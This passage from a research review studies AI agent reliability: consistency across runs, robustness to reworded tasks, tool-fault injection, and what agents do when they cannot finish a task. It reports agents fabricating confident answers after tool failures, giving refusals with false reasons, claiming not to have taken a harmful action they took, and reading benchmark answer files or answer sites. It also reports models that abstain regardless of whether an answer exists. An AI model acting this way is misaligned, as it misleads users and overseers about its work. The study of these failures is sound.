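Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability rose only a little over 24 months while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and showed almost no gain on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85.

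Those two ranges are hard to compare. The weakest agent on GAIA already had a robustness score of 0.86, so no later model could improve on it by more than 0.14. Consistency scores also give an agent full credit for failing every time, so a model that goes from failing nearly every question to solving half of them will often become less consistent. The least and most accurate agents both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. Some of the flat trend therefore comes from how the scores work.

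The low consistency of some strong models is still a real finding. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly, but its outcome consistency was only 0.60. An agent would have a consistency of 0.60 if half of its questions had the same outcome in all five runs, a quarter split four to one and a quarter split three to two. Asking such an agent the same question twice would quite often produce one right answer and one wrong one.

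The agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA their confidence scores got no better at separating wrong answers from correct ones. A shop needs scores that can do this if it wants to send doubtful cases to its staff. On *τ-bench*, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

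### Wording compared with format

On GAIA, rewording the questions lowered accuracy more than changing formats did. The median of the 15 agents kept 82% of its accuracy under rewording, with a range of 66% to 100%. The agent with the best overall reliability score kept only 77%. Under changed formats, the median agent lost no accuracy and the worst kept 91%.

Stronger agents tended to lose less. The five most accurate kept 88% of their accuracy on average, and the five least accurate kept 77%. But the ratios for weak agents are noisy. An agent with 12.9% accuracy gets about 21 of the 165 questions right, so a ratio of 0.66 means it got only seven fewer right.

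The pattern is less clear on the corrected *τ-bench* tasks. The figures below are from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku figures are from an earlier round of results.

| Model | Accuracy | Share kept when reworded | Share kept with changed formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.74 | 1.00 |
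| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy when tasks were reworded and a little when their format changed, which is the reverse of the general finding. But with 26 tasks, its format score means 19 successes, compared with the 20 or 21 expected from its ordinary accuracy. Haiku's rewording score means about eight successes instead of 11. Differences this size between individual models could easily be chance.

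Format changes hurt at least one agent badly. On the tracker's front page, which averages the two tests, one agent has a format score of 0.82. No agent scored below 0.91 on GAIA, so this one must have kept at most about three-quarters of its accuracy on *τ-bench*. A shop about to rename the fields in its order database should run the test on its own agent, whatever the average score is.

### Rewordings that change the task

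The main reason to doubt the rewording result is that the reworded questions may not be equivalent to the originals. Rabanser and colleagues print a sample question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o's first rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. A rewording can also leave out an instruction such as "answer in thousands". Because GAIA requires an exact match, an agent can then fail even if it finds the right number.

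Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all the information. The only subsequent filter they describe removes versions shorter than ten characters and would catch neither problem.

The format test on GAIA helps show how much this matters, because it altered the questions as well as the tool outputs. It put text into lower case, wrote out dates and added a "please" and a "thank you". These changes barely reduced the agents' performance, so superficial changes are unlikely to explain the whole loss from rewording. Some of the loss may come from changes in meaning, but heavier rewording may also confuse an agent even when it has all the facts.

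The gap between the two tests has at least two explanations. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a *τ-bench* agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on GAIA the same mistake can start the agent on the wrong web search and the error compounds. A *τ-bench* agent can also ask the customer for a missing detail, which a GAIA agent can't do.

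A tester can tell with fairly little effort whether a failure comes from a bad rewording or a fragile agent. The tester can have people solve the reworded tasks without seeing the originals, or group failures by rewording instead of by model. If nearly every model solves the original and fails the same new version, the new version is probably flawed.

### Faulty answer keys and faulty harnesses

Wrong answer keys distort the baseline score. In preprint results, GPT-5.2 with extra-high reasoning effort scored 51.6% on all 50 original airline tasks and 67.7% on the 26 in the corrected set, which implies about 34% on the 24 tasks with errors. If the agent had to score 60%, it would fail the original test even without stress, but it would have some margin on the corrected one.

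The retention ratio is less sensitive to wrong answer keys, because a task that the agent fails under every wording lowers both the stressed and the baseline score. GPT-5.2's rewording ratio was 0.84 on the original set and 0.89 on the corrected one. Its calibration looked much worse on the original set, because a wrong key makes an agent that is sure of a right answer look overconfident.

Princeton University's team also audited the harness and found that GAIA agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that host the answers. An agent that finds an answer by searching for the exact text of the question might well do worse when the question is reworded, and the tester would mistake this for sensitivity to wording. The harness lacked a component for opening spreadsheets, so every spreadsheet task failed regardless of the model.

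The team fixed these faults for the final version. The lowest format score was 0.67 in Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, which appears to show the preprint data, and 0.91 in the final table. The selection of models also changed, so the repairs may not account for the whole difference, but fixing a test harness is likely to change scores like these.

Even when a harness is clean, results may depend on its design. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each test and acknowledge that others could give qualitatively different results. They also note that turning off the models' randomness may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the most accurate settings.

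### Is reliability worth measuring separately?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They agree that this holds for a model that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent. But the models they tested were far from perfect accuracy, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as models improve. Imperfect agents with similar accuracy can behave very differently. On GAIA, one agent with 33.2% accuracy kept 73% of it under rewording, while another with 34.4% kept all of it.

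The objection is somewhat plausible for wording, since the more accurate agents did lose less, but less so for consistency, where GPT-5.5 did worse than several much weaker agents.

The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not useful. An agent that always takes the same steps is easier to audit but may adapt less well when those steps don't work. Rabanser and colleagues reply that whoever deploys the agent can reweight the scores or leave some out.

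That is a reasonable answer, but it means that a ranking by overall reliability depends on the weights. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, and ranks eighth of 15, according to its page on Princeton University's *Agent* site. Without consistency, its average rises to about 0.88, roughly level with the best. A shop that handles refunds and a company that brainstorms ideas could reasonably choose different agents from the same results.

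### Newer models and stronger stress

The final results include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models, but not Claude Opus 4.8, which the team had not yet been able to evaluate. Newer releases don't always do better. In Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter ... Then it kept acting*, GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on repeated runs of identical tasks.

Eight of the 15 agents have a perfect format score on GAIA, so their scores on this test don't distinguish them. The published results cover only the medium level of format change, so these agents' margins could be small or very large. Rabanser and colleagues also defined a severe level, at which flight_number is shortened to flt_no, "basic economy" becomes the single letter Y, and irrelevant text surrounds the data. They defined mild, medium and strong levels of rewording too, but their main results use only the hurried-user style. Calculating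 a margin would require runs at these other levels as well.

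## Experiments that make tools and services fail

Fault injection changes what the agent's tools return while keeping the request the same. To test the refund agent, a tester might let the order lookup work, make the payment service fail, and see whether the customer gets a refund, is told about the failure, or receives a false confirmation.

The method is much older than language models. Gupta traces his version to chaos engineering at Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program switched off servers in the live service so that engineers could find weaknesses before they caused a real outage. Experiments on agents mostly use test environments, where a failed refund doesn't affect a real customer.

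### How an injector works

MCP-Injector, built by Iannillo and colleagues, is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. The agent treats the injector as a tool server, and the real server treats it as an agent, so the tester doesn't have to modify either. Each tool call goes through four steps:

1. The injector reads the tool's name and the arguments.
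2. It picks a fault, or none, using a list of weighted fault types and a seeded random-number generator.
3. It blocks the call, delays it, or forwards it and alters the reply.
4. It logs any fault it injected.

The same seed produces the same faults only if the agent makes the same calls. An agent's calls can vary from run to run, so the tester needs the log to know which faults it encountered. Iannillo and colleagues also ran the injector with all faults turned off, to check that the injector itself did no harm. It added at most about half a second per call and made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

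Other injectors give the tester more control over where the fault occurs. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, attach each fault to a named tool and part of its arguments, so every model encounters it at the same point in the task. Some of their faults are real. For "permission denied", they remove a file's permissions, so the operating system refuses to open it. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record a run with working tools, then replay it with one altered reply. A developer can change the agent and rerun it with the same fault to see whether the change helped.

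Many injectors apply a fixed probability to every call, so agents meet more faults on longer tasks, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out. If each call fails with probability 0.2, an agent has a 36% chance of meeting at least one fault in two calls and an 83% chance in eight. Two experiments with the same nominal fault rate can therefore put agents under very different amounts of stress.

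### Types of fault

The table lists the main types, with their shares in MCP-Injector's fault mix.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A message that the call failed | 71.2% |
| Wrong data | A normal-looking reply with altered contents | 15.1% |
| No reply | Nothing, however long it waits | 8.2% |
| Malformed data | Data of the wrong type, such as a number where text belongs | 4.0% |
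| Delay | The correct reply, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |

MCP-Injector leaves out partial data, such as half the rows of an order history, which several other injectors include.

Retrying doesn't help with a permanent fault, so the agent should use another tool or tell the customer that it can't finish. In MCP-Injector, a transient fault affects one call and a permanent fault affects every call after it starts. An intermittent fault stays active for about four calls on average, but has at most a 10% chance of affecting each one.

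### Faults taken from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues wanted their mix of failures to reflect problems that developers have. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had GPT-4o sort 57,240 of the threads by the type and persistence of the failure. About 13,800 described a failure that the injector could imitate. Of these failures, 91% were permanent, 8% intermittent and less than 1% transient.

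These are shares of bug reports, which can differ greatly from the rates at which tools fail in operation. Few people report a timeout that disappears on the second try, and a fault that affects a million calls may produce no more reports than one that affects ten. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the mix a stress profile. They also note that its shape is in line with a study of NASA missions, though in that study 61% of software faults were reliably reproducible, well below the 91% here.

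The injector draws a fault from the mix at the agent's first tool call. If the fault is permanent, it affects every call to every tool until the run ends. This makes the test harsher still, because a bug report may concern only one function on one server. In the log, 99.5% of the injected faults were permanent. In at least 386 of the 450 runs with faults turned on, the agent faced a permanent fault, usually from its first call.

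### What happened to the agents

Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks, each using one server with several tools, on two of OpenAI's openly available models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. They used three agent frameworks: the one supplied with the MCP-Bench test suite, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and LangChain. They ran each combination of model and framework three times per task without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the finished runs from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs got 0.

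Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, but the share of runs that finished fell only from 98% to 93%. A run counts as finished if the agent gives a final answer within the time and step limits, even if that answer is an apology, a guess or half of what the user wanted. Among tasks that the agents finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%. Monitoring only crashes and timeouts would therefore have missed most of the drop in the score.

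Iannillo and colleagues sorted the 450 runs with faults into six outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial degradation | An answer of much lower quality | 56% |
| Unaffected | A score close to normal | 7–19%, depending on model and framework |
| Non-completion | No final answer | 6.7% |
| Tool bypass | A plausible answer with little or no support from the tools | 6.0% |
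| Graceful degradation | The agent admits the problem and offers what it can | About 12–24%, together with the next row |
| Catastrophic completion | A final answer with no useful content | |

The combined range for the last two outcomes is what remains after subtracting the others.

Tool bypass is mostly not a response to faults, since it also happened in 21 of the 450 runs where the injector passed everything through, compared with 27 runs under faults. In one case, the agent converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Answering from memory helps explain why scores on the unit-conversion task fell only 19% under faults, while scores on a task about current trends in video games fell 97%.

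Agents rarely worked out that a fault was permanent. After a failed call, they tried a different tool 57% of the time, which in most runs was broken too, and called the same tool again 21% of the time. In one run, the agent wrote in its reasoning, "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop," but it continued until it ran out of turns.

### Honest failure gets a low score

The scoring doesn't always reward the right behaviour, so a score of 3.23 doesn't necessarily mean poor fault tolerance. When a map tool was down, one agent told the user that it couldn't run the search and offered to try another approach, but it scored 0 on every measure. Iannillo and colleagues criticise their own scoring because it gives an agent that correctly reports an unavailable tool and does its best the same low mark as one that fails to use its tools.

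The problem is serious here because most runs offered no working tool. On a task that needs live data, even a perfect agent could only report the failure, which would score close to 0. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 is good evidence that users got much less of what they asked for, but weaker evidence that the agents handled the faults badly, because low scores include both wrong answers and honest reports of failure. A shop would want to count those separately.

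### Did the larger model do worse?

Under faults, the 120B model finished 91.1% of its 225 runs, leaving 20 unfinished, and the 20B model finished 95.6% of its 225, leaving 10. Without faults, the larger model left seven runs unfinished and the smaller left two, so the faults added 13 unfinished runs for the larger model and eight for the smaller. That difference of five runs could easily be chance. Nearly all the unfinished runs hit the time limit, and a larger model usually takes longer on the same computer, which may account for some of the gap.

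When the larger model did finish, its answers were slightly better, at 3.68 compared with 3.26. Iannillo and colleagues also compared what share of its normal score each model kept. They found no difference, but the uncertainty was wide enough that there could be a substantial one in either direction. The paper tested only two models from one family and detected no advantage for the larger, so its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than its evidence.

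The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built on LangChain kept more of their score than the others, though the statistical evidence is borderline. The number of faults per run also varied by framework, from about two with OpenAI's to almost nine with MCP-Bench's, which makes more tool calls.

### ReliabilityBench: small losses on easy tasks

Gupta's experiment also made tools fail. At his fault level λ = 0.2, each call had a 17.5% chance of a timeout, a rate limit (a refusal because of too many requests) or bad data. The ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). With faults, ReAct's success rate was 7.5 percentage points lower, and Reflexion's was 10 points lower.

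Gupta also gives these losses as slopes of −0.38 and −0.50 "per 0.1 λ", but the correct unit is per 1.0 λ. ReAct lost 7.5 points over 0.2, which is 0.375 per 1.0 λ, or 3.75 points per 0.1. With the printed unit, it would have lost about 75 points by λ = 0.2.

He concludes that reflection may make faults worse. The recovery rates differ by 13.6 points, but with so few faults the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 31 points, even if every fault was independent. If the success rates are averages over all three levels of rewording for the Gemini agents, the losses are 9 and 12 runs out of 120, and a difference of three runs is too small to rank two agent designs.

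The losses seem to depend on wording. With the original wording, ReAct on Gemini failed only two of 80 runs. Faults were present in 40 of the 80, so they can have lowered its success rate by at most two runs in 40, or five points. The loss averaged 7.5 points over all three levels, so it must have been larger on reworded requests, which would mean that the two stresses made each other worse. The counts are small, but this pattern also explains why agents still succeeded in 77 of 80 runs under the mixed faults in Gupta's separate test of each fault type, which apparently used the original wording.

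In that test, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts, 78 with partial data and 75 with rate limits. Gupta finds rate limits the most harmful. This is plausible, since some agents gave up when they should have waited, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs.

### Why did Rabanser and colleagues find almost no effect?

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.2, slightly above Gupta's rate, and most of their 15 models kept nearly all of their accuracy. They concluded that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. Iannillo and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their agents kept only 40% of their score (3.23/8.08). Gupta's agents kept about 90%, much closer to Rabanser and colleagues' result.

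The published pseudocode offers a simple explanation. When the injector triggers a fault, it doesn't pass it straight to the agent. It first retries the call itself, up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105,

so the share of calls on which the agent meets a fault is 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2.1%. In the other cases the agent gets a correct reply after a delay of less than half a second. The accompanying text describes the agent as the one retrying, so the program that ran may have differed from the pseudocode. If it did not, the agents met about a tenth of the faults that the headline figure suggests.

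An agent that makes eight calls would then have a 16% chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 79% at Gupta's rate. Even an agent that failed every task in which a fault occurred would keep 84% of its accuracy. Almost any agent that sometimes retries would score close to 1, so the test couldn't distinguish good agents from mediocre ones.

The experiments also differ in other ways:

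| | Rabanser and colleagues | Gupta | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a fault | About 2.1%, by the pseudocode | 17.5% | All of them, in most runs |
| Does a retry help? | Almost always | For timeouts and rate limits | Rarely |
| Other tools | Working | Mostly working | Usually broken too |
| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | gpt-oss-20B and 120B |
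| Tasks | Web research, airline service | 20 short tasks in four simulated domains | 25 tasks on MCP servers |
| Scoring | Share of normal accuracy kept, up to 1 | Correct end state | Quality from 0 to 10 |

### Which differences matter?

The best evidence on persistence is from Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, who gave nine models the same 400 tasks under four kinds of fault. The faults were either signalled or silent, and either cleared after one call or made a tool permanently useless. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route, or stopped when there was no other route, so honest failure could count as a success. With a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, the average recovery rates were:

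| | Clears after one call | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

With the same models and tasks, making a signalled fault permanent cut recovery by more than half. We would therefore expect a large gap between the results of MCP-Injector, where nearly all faults were permanent, and those of Rabanser and colleagues, whose faults almost never survived a retry. Silent faults, which lowered recovery even more, made up about a fifth of the faults in MCP-Injector and at most a tenth of those in Rabanser and colleagues' study.

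Agents don't always retry a failed call, even when a retry would work. Without the warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed and 49% with signalled faults that cleared after one call. Adding the warning raised the second figure to 75.5%. The system prompt can therefore matter as much as the kind of fault, but few of these comparisons take it into account.

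*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern with a single fault per run, in 1,920 trials of six models. Kraishan checked whether each run ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. The baseline was 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Runs with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value matched about 60% of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Without the repeated fault-free runs, all four faults would have looked harmful.

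The fault's persistence may not have caused Kraishan's result. He describes the missing tool as the only fault that retrying can't fix, but he also writes that each fault occurs only once and later calls work normally. If the tool came back, the agents may have failed tasks because they acted on the message that it was gone.

An agent's success also depends on whether it has another way to complete the task. Kaynar and colleagues built an alternative method into each of their 30 tasks and tested four models in 2,100 runs with faults. Agents got the right result in 60.0% of runs with timeouts and in 58.6% of runs where a file or other resource was permanently "not found". The success rates may be similar because an agent can list a folder and find the right file. But agents succeeded in only 6.6% of runs with "permission denied" errors, which were also permanent. The researchers had blocked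 the most direct fix, changing the file's permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

That result shows how a stronger model can tolerate faults better when it can still do something useful. When every tool is broken, a stronger model has far fewer ways to use its extra ability, which may be why Iannillo and colleagues saw no benefit from size. Across six openly available models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of ordinary task success but only 4.9 more points of recovery. The models differed in more than size, so the comparison is rough.

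Model strength is still a poor explanation for the gap between 40% and nearly 100%. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including weak ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and most of the 15 were near 100%.

The tasks probably explain some of the difference in results, because a model whose tools fail can answer some questions from memory but not others. The scoring must also contribute, since only Iannillo and colleagues graded the quality of answers on a scale. An agent that reports that a tool is unavailable fails under all three scoring systems, but the agents tested by Gupta and by Rabanser and colleagues could usually do better than that.

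The results most likely differ because the experiments measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents cope with rare, brief faults, and found that they mostly do. Iannillo and colleagues tested what agents produce when almost nothing works. Neither result gives a margin, and a shop whose payment service fails for an hour at a time falls between the conditions they tested.

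### An experiment to separate the explanations

The easiest check would be to repeat Rabanser and colleagues' fault test with the injector's own retries turned off. The agent would then see faults on about 20% of calls instead of about 2%. If most models still kept nearly all of their accuracy, the hidden retries would not explain the conflict with Gupta's results. If they kept only around 90% of it, the conflict would largely disappear.

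A fuller experiment would use the same agents, prompts and tasks throughout and vary three things independently:

- whether the fault clears after one call or lasts until the end of the run
- whether it affects one tool or all of them
- whether it is signalled or silent

That makes eight conditions, plus a fault-free one. With 100 tasks, each run five times per condition, the experiment would take 4,500 runs per agent. Each task should have a known alternative route that works when one tool is down. Zhu and colleagues' design covers persistence and signalling, but each of their permanent faults disables a single tool, so it can't show what happens when all the tools fail.

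If scores fall mainly because a failure is permanent, they should drop sharply when one tool fails permanently, even though the others still work. If they fall mainly because no working route is left, they should stay fairly high until all the tools fail. Running a weak and a strong model through all nine conditions would show whether the stronger model's advantage appears mainly when there is another route to find.

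The tester should log every fault that reaches the agent and sort the results into correct answers, honest reports of failure and wrong answers presented as correct. Kaynar and colleagues used these three groups, and two language models acting as judges agreed on 94% of the runs. Iannillo and colleagues have published their result files, so a tester could sort their 450 runs with faults the same way before paying for new runs.

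## What AI systems do when they cannot complete a task

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) uses an invented case to define four responses. A bank customer asks an agent for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The agent calls the right tool with the right account number. The reply has a success status, but the balance field contains only "#Zx!!". The table adds correct recovery, which the paper's experiment ruled out by returning the same bad reply to every call.

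| Response | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Correct recovery | The right balance, which the agent found by another route, such as a recent statement |
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." |
| Hedged answer | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." |
| Refusal with a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances." |
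| Fabrication | "The current balance is $4,182.30." |

The refusal gives a false reason, because the tool is meant for looking up balances. A customer who believes it will stop asking, while one who gets the honest report knows to try again later. Sethi and colleagues also count "The current balance is #Zx!!" as a fabrication if it comes without a warning. That reply is useless, but the customer can see that something is wrong, whereas $4,182.30 looks like any other balance.

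A tester needs more than the chat to sort replies this way. The tester needs the true balance to tell recovery from fabrication, and the tool's reply to tell an honest report from a false excuse. A tester who injects the fault will have both pieces of information.

### From repetition to invented facts

Even language models without tools have fallback behaviours when they cannot complete a task. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) gave models the opening of a numbered list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings. The rings have only five, so a model that continues the list has to fill the remaining places with something else. Across 95 questions of this kind, small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated items they had already listed. Larger ones, trained on the same data, gave more correct answers but filled the remaining places with invented ones. Longer training and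 instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also shifted models from repeating items towards inventing them.

The researchers also asked for lists of facts about people who don't exist, such as a list of manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". None of the Pythia models declined to answer. About 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion weights were invented facts, compared with over 30% from larger ones.

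This change makes failure harder to notice. A list that contains "blue" six times is obviously broken, but a reader has to look up a plausible title to learn that it is false. Choosing words more randomly, a common fix for repetition, also produced more invented facts.

The test pushed models towards inventing facts, since it required 25 items and many of the models were built only to continue text. But they still invented facts when shown examples of how to abstain. One instruction-tuned model, Llama 3 70B, often stopped early or changed the subject, though.

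### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, for instance by asking for the missing weight. Some hedged answers also count as abstaining. Model size made almost no difference to the score among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

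Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It lowered abstention by an average of 24% in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, compared with the models they were built from. The comparison is a good one because each pair shares a base model, but two pairs can't establish a rule for all reasoning models. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on mathematics questions but no better at abstaining. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

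The models' reasoning often mentioned that something was missing, but they then gave a definite answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted five open models while they worked on unsolvable mathematics problems and asked why the problem had no solution. The models could often explain the flaw, even in runs that would otherwise have ended with an invented answer. Although the prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", the models abstained at rates from 17% for the 8-billion-weight R1-Distill-Llama to 54% for the 14-billion-weight Qwen3. Larger models abstained more often here, unlike in *AbstentionBench*. In some runs the model kept restating the problem until it ran out of space without reaching an answer, much like the loops Ivgi and colleagues saw in weak models.

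Newer models still often fail to abstain when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction, using 6,069 cases that called for abstention. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained in 39.0% of cases, and the worst in 9.2%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort again lowered abstention, and model size had little effect.

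A high abstention rate isn't necessarily a good sign, though. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice science questions, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong one in its place. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option, and GPT-5.6 Terra on none. Replacing the correct option raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. The models differed mostly in how often they answered at all, whether or not a correct option was present.

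### Agents that should stop

A test must include tasks that the agent should complete if it is to separate good judgement from general caution. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should complete one and should decline or ask a question in the other, perhaps because a tool no longer works. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

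The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped on 59.1% of the tasks they should not have completed. An agent that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the paired task that it should not have completed.

Agents did comparatively well when the reason to stop was a failed tool:

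| Model | Both versions right | Stopped when the tool failed, on tasks it could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each agent tried each task once, so the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. When the evidence conflicted, for example when a file was dated 2024 but a register listed 2025, the same three models got only 30% to 40% of pairs right.

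*AgentAbstain* also found two responses that the bank example leaves out. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that it was declining. In 2.6%, it took the harmful action and then told the user that it had not. In one task, several models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

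When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received it in a tool's reply. As with the unsolvable mathematics problems, the model often continued despite having the evidence.

### Right, wrong and honest answers after a fault

An agent that doesn't stop may still recover. Kaynar and colleagues compared the final answer with the true one in each of their 2,100 runs with faults. They counted a failure as honest if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or stated no result. The last column below shows fabricated answers as a share of all runs that did not end correctly.

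| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

Haiku recovered more than three times as often as the smaller Llama, but about half of its failures were confident wrong answers. A user who sees Haiku usually succeed would have little reason to doubt those wrong answers. DeepSeek's results show that a model can recover more often without having this problem.

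The fabrication rate also varied by type of fault, ranging from 6.1% when a database was locked to 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. In one task the correct total revenue was $48,750. A truncated read returned half of the rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows.

The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it had no effect because the tool returned something the fault could not degrade, such as a single row or an error message. In another 17 runs, the fault did not occur because the agent never made the affected call. If all the fabrications came from the 223 runs in which data was missing, the fabrication rate in those runs was about 56%.

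Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model explains 3.8%, so neither helps much in predicting how a single run will end.

### Silent ingestion

An agent might fabricate because it has retried a broken tool until it is nearly out of steps and has to say something. Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated a visibly failing call when the fault was permanent:

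| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Most agents that fabricated had not been retrying. The researchers call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts bad data as valid when it first arrives, doesn't check or mention it, and bases its answer on it.

The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A truncated file doesn't count as a visible failure, so most runs with bad data fall in the top row no matter what the agent did next. Among runs where a tool refused access outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% no matter how often the agent retried. The downward trend therefore seems to come largely from differences in the mix of faults between rows.

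Partial or malformed data reached the agent in 609 runs. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Agents therefore rarely questioned such data, but repeating the call would not have helped, because these faults returned the same damaged data every time. An agent would have needed a different check, such as comparing the number of rows with the number it expected.

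The best evidence is an experiment in which the same tool failed at the same point and only the content of its reply varied. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply held misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it marked the data as unavailable. The rates of correct answers were 42.0%, 55.6% and 60.5%, respectively.

When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct recovery hardly changed. This need not conflict with *AbstentionBench*, because Kirichenko and colleagues compared differently trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without a reasoning step. Reasoning training could make a model too willing to answer, even if writing out its reasoning sometimes helps it catch a bad reply.

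### Signalled and silent faults

Sethi and colleagues tested much the same distinction on simpler tasks. Their benchmark has 1,024 questions about invented bank accounts, flights, patients and other records. The agent must call a tool that always returns an unusable reply. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed in the system prompt to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

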